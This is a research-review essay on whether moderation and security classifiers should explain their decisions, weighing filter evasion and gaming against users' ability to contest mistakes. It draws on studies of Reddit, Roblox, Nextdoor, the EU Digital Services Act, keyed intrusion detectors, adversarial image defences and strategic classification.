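Outsiders can still infer part of the list when it is kept private. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) describes surrogate classifiers trained to reproduce the moderation of individual subreddits, which the researchers used to work out which terms each community seemed to remove. They tested 60 of the classifiers on 50 harmless comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 classifiers flagged all 50. The researchers took this as a sign that many communities have little tolerance for any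 talk about moderators. It could also be a flaw in the surrogates, since chatbots wrote the test comments and no real moderator ruled on them.

Some subreddits publish their moderation logs, including the words that AutoModerator matched. Alipour and colleagues analysed 4.3 million actions over five years from 24 of these communities. About one action in seven belonged to a dispute, in which two moderators made opposite decisions about the same comment. Nearly half of the disputed actions came from cases that involved a bot. When a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, the person directly reversed the bot's removal 93% of the time.

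The mistakes were mostly easy to see. By the researchers' measure of difficulty, the right decision was clearer from the text in these cases than in undisputed cases handled by human moderators. MIT Technology Review (2019) described AutoModerator's drawback similarly, writing, "Humans still have to clean up after it."

These figures don't give AutoModerator's error rate, because a wrong removal counts as disputed only if somebody looks at it and disagrees. In some political communities, crude keyword rules removed harmless comments, and most of those comments stayed removed. The communities studied had also volunteered to publish their logs, and many covered politics or other controversial subjects. Even in these logs, only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments had a reason that the researchers could interpret.

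Nobody seems to have used the public logs to measure gaming of AutoModerator's rules. One could compare the months before and after a subreddit began publishing its log. If publication made evasion easier, the rules should match fewer comments afterwards, and human moderators should have to remove more.

### Probing a filter that gives no reasons

Roblox is a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its chat filter replaces blocked text with hash marks and doesn't show which rule the text broke. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and transcribed about two million messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

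To study evasion, Kaushik and colleagues read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had already masked. Many of these users kept rewording their messages and refining their methods based on what got through, although no one had explained the filter to them.

The researchers chose people with at least seven masked messages and stopped when additional users revealed no new methods. This is a sensible way to catalogue evasion methods, but it can't show how common evasion is. Most people whose messages the filter masks may move on without trying to evade it. The study also had no comparison group that received explanations, so it doesn't show whether reasons would have helped these users evade the filter faster.

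The hash marks are a kind of feature-level reason. Roblox often masks only part of a message, and if one word out of six turns into hash marks, the sender knows which word triggered the filter. So the study is good evidence that people probe a filter that gives no written reasons, but weaker evidence about a filter that gives no information. Masking the whole message would reveal less, but it would also hide harmless words and leave a child with less idea of what was wrong.

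Kaushik and colleagues recommend looking more closely at users whose messages the filter keeps masking, because a few of them account for most of the masked content. This would make each further attempt riskier for the user, and may do more good than withholding a reason from someone who can try again within seconds.

### Filtering without telling the author

A platform can avoid giving clues by hiding a post from other people without telling its author. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials of such filtering on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial followed 100,000 users and filtered offensive content from what half of them saw.

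In the 2022 trial, a comment could be filtered only after another member had reported it, when many people had already read it. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The second trial, which began in November 2023, scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Filtering had no significant effect in either trial on how often people visited the site or how much they posted, including offensive content, although the trials were large enough to detect very small effects.

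Grüning and Katsaros conclude that this kind of filtering changes what people see but not what they do. But the trials randomly assigned readers, not authors, so they tested whether people who see less offensive content write less of it themselves, and apparently they don't. The trials didn't test how authors react when a platform hides their posts, because an author's posts could disappear from the feeds of half the participants whichever group the author was in.

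An earlier study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and others, which Grüning and Katsaros describe, comes closer to that question. Facebook removed some comments and notified the commenters, and filtered others from view without a notice. Commenters were less likely to post similar comments after a removal, but filtering had no significant effect on them. Because removals came with a notice, either the removal or the notice may have made the difference. Still, filtering without a notice has a drawback if the aim is to change behaviour, since people can't learn from a decision they don't know about.

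### What moderation professionals and players say

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. Several said platforms believe that transparency helps people manipulate their systems. One participant said that companies are reluctant to be open about their processes "because they are afraid of the bad actors who game their systems". The same participant complained that the public rules are usually so vague that different users interpret them differently.

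Participants widely agreed that moderation should be transparent. One described appealing a removal on TikTok and being told only that the post had broken the community guidelines. Whether or not the appeal succeeded, the user never learned what the supposed violation was, and so didn't know how to avoid repeating it. Another participant said secrecy also deprives companies of useful criticism from outside experts, which is the old argument for open design.

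The workshops are good evidence that companies fear gaming and that this fear affects what they tell users. They did not measure how much gaming any particular disclosure caused. A company that withholds reasons cannot easily know what would have happened if it had given them.

In games, secrecy also affects the people who report abuse. Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19. Whether players believed a report would achieve anything depended partly on the reporting system's transparency and the developer's reputation. If players stop reporting the abuse that a filter misses, the developer loses a way to find the filter's weaknesses.

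Earlier research reviewed by Yin and colleagues describes a different sort of gaming, in which players report people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who is falsely reported has a particularly strong claim to know the accusation. Yin and colleagues also cite the Santa Clara Principles, guidelines that advocacy groups and academics launched in 2018. Under these, a platform should tell users which rule they broke and how it applies to what they posted, and should offer a fair appeal. The recommended explanation covers the finding about the post, not the classifier's features.

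### What Article 17 requires

The EU's Digital Services Act turns much of this into law. Under Article 17, a hosting service must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" to a user whose content it restricts because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the opening of the article, which covers demoting a post as well as removing it, so a platform can't avoid the duty by showing a rule-breaking post to fewer people. It might still argue that the duty doesn't apply to filters like Nextdoor's, which targeted content that came close to breaking the rules without clearly doing so.

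The statement of reasons required by the EU's Digital Services Act must describe the restriction, the facts behind the decision and any use of automated means. If the platform relies on its own terms, the text published by the Council of the EU requires it to identify the term and explain why the content is incompatible with it. The statement must also tell the user how to challenge the decision. Platforms don't have to provide a statement when they restrict deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

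Article 17(4) requires this information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". In particular, the information should reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the available remedies.

The article doesn't mention trigger words, weights or attributions, and its wording suggests that it doesn't normally require them. It requires platforms to explain why the content breaks the rule, which is different from explaining why a classifier gave it a high score. In the "entrenched" case, the matching string fully explains the removal but gives no reason to think the comment broke the rule. A platform that says a post gives out somebody's address has provided the explanation the article requires, whichever features its classifier used.

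Platforms arguably should give more detail when an automated match was the only basis for a removal. The required detail is meant to let users challenge removals effectively, and a user who doesn't know about the match may be unable to do so. A platform could reply that naming the match would help people evade the filter, and that "reasonably possible under the given circumstances" allows it to leave the match out. The text supports both readings to some extent.

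*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the standard in Article 17(4) has no benchmark or guidance on how to interpret it, so platforms largely decide for themselves how specific to be. The Act has applied generally since 17 February 2024 and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Transition Pathways' *Digital Services Act*. But without a benchmark, it is hard for a regulator or a platform trying to comply to tell when a statement is vague enough to violate the Act.

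### Billions of statements with few reasons

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database listed about 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. Each statement has to use one of 17 broad categories, such as violence or protection of minors. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law.

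Platforms leave the optional fields for further detail largely unused. In one study cited by Ranucci and colleagues, nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. The categories are also part of the problem, because one is a catch-all for other violations of the platform's terms. Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. The catch-all technically applies to any violation, since every breach of a platform's rules is also a breach of its terms.

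*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) likewise finds that platforms can meet the formal requirements with minimal or vague details. It also mentions a platform that reported no automated actions in the database, although the platform's own transparency report indicated some automation.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined the content of one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, or 24 under a stricter reading, no free-text field explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts behind its decision, which is enough to pass an automatic check that the field isn't blank. The sample is small, 23 of the statements came from a single day, and a language model did the initial coding, which Brandes then checked.

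The one statement that passed the stricter reading concerned a browser extension that the platform had removed for requesting two permissions it didn't use. The statement listed both permissions. That is about as specific as a reason can be, yet it creates hardly any risk of gaming, because a developer who drops the two permissions has fixed the problem.

Brandes didn't examine the notices that users receive, which may be more specific than the public entries. For instance, none of the 25 entries explained how to appeal, but the database has no field for that, and the law requires the information in the notice. Researchers would have to collect some notices from users and compare them with the public entries to find out how specific the notices are.

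There is also a good reason for the public version to be less detailed. A private notice reaches one person and covers one post, but if billions of public entries listed the words that triggered each decision, anyone could compile them into an approximate list of every large platform's filters.

### Contesting a mistake without the word list

A user who wants to contest a mistake usually needs to know the rule and the part of the post that supposedly broke it. Someone accused of publishing a private address can then explain that the address is their own shop's. They don't need to know how much each word contributed to the classifier's score.

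Having to write such a finding can also expose an error before the user hears about it. A moderator who tried to explain how the phrase "entrenched in education" broke a ban on transgender topics would have noticed that it didn't. This safeguard is weaker if a language model writes the finding, but large platforms make too many decisions for people to write every reason.

The match or attribution is most useful to whoever reviews the appeal. Under Article 20 of the Act, users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and platforms can't decide the complaints solely by automated means. A reviewer who sees the matched string next to the comment can correct an obvious mistake in seconds without telling the user what the string was. But the user has to trust the reviewer, and experiences like the TikTok appeal give users little reason to. Users can take a dispute to a certified body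 outside the platform, and the platform could show that body the match in confidence.

Secrecy is also harder on honest users than on persistent abusers. Someone blocked by mistake may post once, get no useful answer and give up. The people in the Roblox sample kept trying and learned something from each attempt. If retries are unlimited, a feature-level reason would probably give a determined abuser little extra help, but it could greatly help someone who would otherwise never find out what went wrong.

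None of these studies compared rule-level with feature-level reasons. A platform could test the difference by randomly giving some users the rule, some a finding about their post, and some the matching words as well. It would need people to read a sample of each group's later posts, because the filter's count would miss posts that evaded it. It should also record how many appeals succeeded, since a trial that measured only gaming would leave out the main benefit.

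Until someone runs such a trial, the browser extension example suggests a reasonable rule of thumb. A platform can safely name a feature if changing it would remove the harm, as with an unused permission or a slur. It has more reason to withhold a feature that merely tends to accompany harm, especially where a single successful evasion could do very serious harm, as when an adult is trying to groom a child. Filters that rely on such features are also likely to catch innocent people, who will find it hardest to guess why. It is very important to them that the person reviewing their appeal can see what the filter matched.

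## Detectors with keys, hidden features and undisclosed defences

A platform that shows the matched text to its appeal reviewers but not to its users must keep that text secret under constant probing. Keeping its spam filter private did not work well for AOL, and neither did hashing feature names for Chrome. Some researchers have therefore tried to give detectors a proper key, so that everything else about them can be public.

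### An intrusion detector with a key

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed an intrusion detector with a secret key in *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*. An intrusion detector monitors network traffic for attacks. Theirs was an anomaly detector, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags traffic that differs too much from it. Attackers who know what traffic passes as normal can try to imitate that traffic. Mrdovic and Perunicic thought cryptography had escaped this kind of arms race by putting all its secrecy into the key, and they wanted to do the same for detectors.

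Their detector cuts web traffic into "words" wherever one of a chosen set of characters occurs. During training it stores every word that it finds in normal traffic. It then scores each new packet of data by the share of unfamiliar words:

score = 100 × new words / all words in the packet

The first version used 20 dividing characters suited to web traffic and learned about 33,000 words. Most normal packets scored below 10, while every packet in 15 test attacks scored at least 55.

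The key is the set of dividing characters. A different set produces different words, so an attacker who knows the method but not the set can't tell which words the detector has stored. Mrdovic and Perunicic tried a random set of 20 characters and another of 15. The lowest score for an attack packet was 55 with one and 56 with the other, and normal traffic scored about as low as before. The key was also fairly easy to replace. The detector needed about four days of normal traffic for training, but an operator who had recorded that traffic could reuse it to retrain the detector with a new key.

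Mrdovic later developed the idea into KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System), which appeared in 2010. Juan Tapiador and colleagues found in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) that an attacker who could send inputs and get feedback could recover the key with only a small number of queries. They concluded that KIDS did not provide the security its designers had claimed.

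KIDS lacked the first of the two properties that a key needs, because attackers could infer its key from use. The large number of possible keys didn't prevent this. The 2008 version allows more than 10²² ways to choose 20 dividing characters from the 119 available. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take hundreds of millions of years, but 75 yes-or-no answers are in principle enough to identify the right one. A good cipher makes it impractical to work out the key from its outputs. A detector's outputs reveal much more about its key, because they have to follow the content of its inputs fairly closely for it to detect anything.

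*Randomized anagram revisited* reports a similar failure in Anagram, another anomaly detector, which used a secret mask when processing packets. An attacker who could interact with Anagram briefly could recover the mask, and evasion was then easier than if Anagram had never used one. This is worse than leaking a cipher key, which leaves the message about as exposed as if it were unencrypted.

Both attacks depend on feedback, so a keyed detector is safer if it alerts the operator without telling the sender. Explanations would make these attacks easier. If a detector like the one from 2008 listed the words that had raised a packet's score, the list would show where it had cut the traffic and so reveal part of the key.

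The key matters only if detectors with different keys make different mistakes. But all the detectors have to be accurate, so they will classify most inputs the same way, and an input that gets past one may well get past another. Making the detectors differ more will probably make some of them less accurate.

### A second classifier that attackers can't query

KIDS's answers revealed its secret because they all depended on it. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) proposes a secret that does not affect the classifier's answers.

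Sethi and colleagues assumed that determined attackers would get past any classifier they could query, and asked what the defender could do next. If the classifier uses every informative feature, a patient attacker learns to imitate legitimate inputs on all of them. The defender then struggles to detect the attack or retrain the classifier, because the harmful inputs look just like the harmless ones.

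One defence is to leave half the features out of the classifier that gives the verdicts and train a second classifier on that half, using it only to detect attacks. Attackers can query the first classifier as often as they like without learning that the hidden features matter. If they imitate legitimate inputs only in the features that affect the verdict, the second classifier may detect the attack from the hidden features.

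On the phishing data set, one of five in the experiments, the attackers got 99% of their inputs past the main classifier, whether it used all the features or half of them. A classifier trained on the hidden features would have let through only 47% of those inputs. Across all five data sets, that figure ranged from 32% to 67%.

Leaving out half the features always reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points, which Sethi and colleagues describe as marginal. On the phishing data, however, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.4%, so the classifier made about 50% more mistakes. An operator would have to accept those extra mistakes every day, even when nobody was attacking. A hidden classifier that catches half of the evasions is also useful only if those detections aren't lost among false alarms about ordinary users.

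Spreading a classifier's weight across features made the malware detector Drebin harder to evade, but Sethi and colleagues found that it made almost no difference against attackers who would accept any input that passed. Malware authors need a particular program to keep working, but someone who only wants to get a fake account approved may not care what the account looks like.

Sethi and colleagues argue that their proposal doesn't directly violate Kerckhoffs's principle, which they take to mean that security should not rely solely on withholding information. Attackers may know every feature the defender collects, and the defender only misleads them about which ones are important.

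This is a weak reading of the principle. Kerckhoffs asked what would happen if the enemy captured the system, and an attacker who learned of the second classifier would know to imitate the hidden features too. A better defence of the proposal is that the choice of hidden features can work as a key. Sethi and colleagues chose theirs at random, so a defender could publish the method and keep only the choice secret. Unlike the key in KIDS, this choice can't leak through the main classifier's answers.

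It is still an imperfect key. Attackers may notice that a feature everybody considers a sign of phishing has no effect on the verdict, and guess why. The defender also has to act on the second classifier's detections, and if they lead to accounts being blocked immediately, attackers can start learning from those decisions. Replacing the key takes a lot of work, because the defender has to retrain both classifiers, and attackers can then study any hidden feature that moves into the main one.

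Publishing attributions for the main classifier would not directly reveal the key. The attributions would correctly give the hidden features a value of zero, but they would mislead anyone who took them to describe the whole system, including an honest user trying to understand why an investigator took an interest in their account.

### Whether to say that a model has a defence

A defender could try to hide only whether the model has a defence at all, which is a much smaller secret. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much keeping that secret helps defenders of image classifiers. They chose to study this kind of disclosure partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have advocated being open about defences.

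In their setting, the attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, hoping that the classifier will mislabel it. The attacker can't inspect or query the target and gets one attempt per image, so must prepare entirely on a surrogate model. The attacker must choose between an ordinary surrogate and one that researchers have defended, for example by training it on manipulated images.

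Fenaux and colleagues tested nine published attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. The models classify images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 categories. The table shows the average share of images that the targets misclassified. Each range covers three defended surrogates of different strength.

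| Target | No attack | Attack using undefended surrogates | Attack using defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |

Attackers did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended models, an undefended surrogate beat even the best defended one by an average of 49.20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25.05 points on ImageNet. Against defended models, even the least effective defended surrogate beat an undefended one, by 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 points on ImageNet. A few of the weaker attacks didn't follow this pattern. How well the surrogate resisted attack made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need a particularly good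 defended model.

Knowing which kind of model the target is would therefore help an attacker. But the table also shows that having a defence protects a model far more than hiding the defence does. On CIFAR-10, attacks using the best-matched surrogates caused errors on 77.4% of images for undefended targets and at most 21.3% for defended ones.

### What the announcement costs

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much disclosure harms the defender by comparing two games. In the first, attacker and defender choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice. In the second, the defender chooses first and announces the choice, and the attacker responds. Their measure is the difference in the error rate between the two games.

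These are the error rates for one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet:

| | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces a defended model can expect the attacker to match it, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. Announcing an undefended model would be much worse, at 58.16%. When the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. Both of the attacker's options then lead to the same error rate:

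0.2153 × 58.16% + 0.7847 × 30.01% ≈ 36.07%

0.2153 × 34.84% + 0.7847 × 36.41% ≈ 36.07%

The announcement therefore leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off. For the same attack on CIFAR-10 it does no harm, because a defended model does better whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The defender has no reason to use an undefended model, so the attacker can predict the choice without the announcement.

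Disclosure weakened the defence in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and weakened the defence by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These small numbers depend on which models the researchers picked. They used the middle one of their three defended surrogates for the games. Using the weakest one instead raises the figure for the ImageNet example from 0.34 points to 0.53. The results show that even a single fact about a defence can help an attacker, but they don't show very precisely how much.

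Disclosure also could not have helped the defender in this comparison, because Fenaux and colleagues required a defender who discloses to commit to one kind of model. Suppose the defender instead announced that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, and made a new random choice for each image. The attacker would know the odds but still achieve only 36.07%, because both of the attacker's options give the same result. The defender is therefore harmed only by revealing the particular choice, not by publishing the policy. This matches Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows how likely each key is but not which one the sender picked.

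This kind of random choice works best when attackers get only one attempt. Sethi and colleagues found that randomising a classifier's verdicts reduced attackers' success by about 23% on average, but attackers who accounted for the randomness regained about 17%.

In the short version for the AAMAS conference, Fenaux and colleagues suggest that defenders use several defences, especially ones that don't share weaknesses. This seems more practical than running an undefended model some of the time. It would also give the defender more options, so keeping the choice secret might be more useful.

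### From images to safety classifiers

Attackers who prepare on a surrogate do better if it resembles the target, and this should also hold for safety classifiers. The malware studies by Rosenberg's and Sun's teams found a similar effect when the models shared features. Any disclosure that helps an attacker choose or build a better surrogate could therefore make attacks more effective, even if it reveals nothing about individual decisions.

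The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The image attacks could change every pixel a little, and any wrong label counted as a success. Someone who wants to get malware past a scanner needs one specific mistake and can't change the file so freely. The surrogates and targets in each test were also trained on the same public collection of pictures, whereas a company may train its spam filter on private mail, which would make a good surrogate harder to build. But most spammers and abusive commenters can try again, so they may find out whether a defence works without being told.

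Fenaux and colleagues also didn't test feature attributions, which reveal far more than whether a model has a defence, though attackers can often derive them for themselves. The study measures how much it helps attackers to know about a defence when they couldn't have found out otherwise, and few secrets about a widely used classifier are that well protected.

Earlier tests had used only undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the strongest attacks could do almost four times as much damage to defended models as these surrogates indicated. Their research depended on other researchers having published their defended models. Attackers can use those models too, but developers who relied on the earlier tests now know that their defences are weaker than they thought.

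### When secrecy hurts the decision-maker

The games between attacker and defender are zero-sum, so anything that helps one side hurts the other. But many people who adapt to a classifier are not attackers. A shop may reword its newsletter to avoid a spam filter, and a loan applicant may pay off a small debt to improve a credit score. Economists and computer scientists call the study of such responses strategic classification.

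Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the basic model in 2016. The decision-maker publishes a classifier f, and each person decides whether to change their features from x to x′. In a simple version, the person chooses x′ to maximise

v × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f is 1 if the classifier accepts them and 0 if it doesn't, v is what acceptance is worth to them, and c is the cost of the change. The decision-maker wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything, so it must choose a classifier that will still be accurate after everyone has responded. Such a classifier can be very hard to compute, but Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for certain kinds of cost.

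For example, ten people apply for loans, with natural scores from 1 to 10, and the six who score 5 or more would repay. Applicants can raise their scores, and a loan is worth the effort of gaining two points but not three. The number of wrong decisions depends on where the lender puts the cut-off and what applicants know about it:

| Lender's policy | How applicants respond | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
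| Publishes a cut-off of 5 | 3 and 4 raise their scores to 5 | 2 |
| Publishes a cut-off of 7 | 5 and 6 raise their scores to 7 | 0 |
| Keeps a cut-off of 7 secret, and applicants think it is 6 | 4 and 5 raise their scores to 6, and 6 does nothing | 2 |
| Keeps a cut-off of 7 secret, and applicants think it is 8 | 6 and 7 raise their scores to 8, and 5 gives up | 1 |
| Keeps a cut-off of 5 secret, and nobody responds | No change | 0 |

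When the lender publishes a cut-off of 7, everyone who should get a loan gets one, because the lender has allowed for two points of gaming and applicants know what score they need. Hiding the same cut-off leads the lender to refuse people who would have repaid, and who would have made the effort to reach 7 if they had known they needed it.

Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues studied this situation in 2021 and defined the price of opacity as a classifier's error when hidden minus its error when published. In the third row of the table, the price is two wrong decisions out of ten. They also gave a condition that guarantees a positive price, which means the decision-maker makes fewer errors by publishing.

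However, this comparison holds the classifier fixed. A lender who planned to keep the cut-off secret could use the simpler rule in the last row, a cut-off of 5, and make no mistakes as long as no applicants responded to it. If applicants found out, the lender would make two mistakes, as in the first row.

The harm done by keeping a safety classifier secret depends on who would use the information. Telling malware authors a scanner's threshold has no benefit, because none of them deserves to get past it. But honest senders and site owners also want to know how to avoid being flagged by spam filters and phishing warnings. If an operator makes its filter stricter to allow for gaming and then tells nobody how it works, the filter may mostly catch honest people who didn't know they had to adjust.

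### A scoring rule tested in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested strategic classification with people in Kenya. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had previously put such a method into practice and measured how it performed under real manipulation. They registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

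They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them. The app imitated digital credit services, which use phone data to decide how much to lend. One message offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Others offered rewards for behaviour such as using a phone like an intelligent person. The average weekly payment was about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, which was $4.80 according to an earlier study.

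First, the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour. They randomly assigned participants simple rules that paid for one kind of behaviour, such as making more calls, and recorded how much that behaviour changed. People found outgoing messages and calls easier to change than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. Participants who described themselves as good with technology changed their behaviour more easily.

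The researchers then put these costs into a model. With a single behaviour, a weight of β and a cost of c, a person whose natural behaviour is x will change it to

x* = x + β/c

so their score rises by β²/c. If β is 2 and everyone's cost is 1, every score rises by 4. The decision-maker can simply subtract 4, and the gaming does no harm. But if some people have a cost of 4, their scores rise by only 1, and two people who were equally qualified now end up 3 points apart. Halving the weight reduces this gap to 0.75 points, although the rule then makes less use of whatever the behaviour reveals about people.

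A strategy-robust rule strikes this balance for all the behaviours together, whereas standard methods of simplifying a rule may keep a behaviour that predicts well even if people can easily fake it.

In the final stage, Björkegren and colleagues compared strategy-robust rules with standard ones and varied how much participants knew about the rule they faced. Disclosing the details reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, but that of strategy-robust rules by only 9.3%. Designing the rule for disclosure therefore made the loss 59% smaller.

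The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 11% to 35% for standard rules, 1% to 18% for strategy-robust ones, and 22% to 96% for the share of the loss removed, so the direction of the result is much better established than its size. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), but "robust" is more accurate than "proof" because disclosure still did some damage.

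This comes close to measuring marginal gain directly. The participants who didn't know the details still knew what the app was trying to predict and that they would earn more by influencing it, so the comparison shows how much the details added to what people could guess. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be to compare attackers who know only that a filter looks for phishing with attackers who also have its weights.

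The 23% figure shouldn't be applied to a phishing filter. The participants had permission to game the app and risked nothing by trying, unlike a phisher, who may lose an account. But they were ordinary phone users with a few dollars at stake, whereas professional attackers have more skill, more to gain and colleagues to share what they learn with. Linear rules based on phone use may also be easier to understand and manipulate than a large neural network.

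An operator could run a similar experiment before deciding what to publish. It could pay testers to get harmless imitations of phishing pages past a private copy of its filter. One group would be told only the filter's general purpose, another would get the explanation of a single decision, and a third would get the full attributions. If the groups did about equally well, the operator would have little reason to keep the attributions secret from people with similar skills. If the full attributions helped a lot, the operator could see which features the testers had exploited, retrain the filter to rely less on those features, and repeat the experiment.
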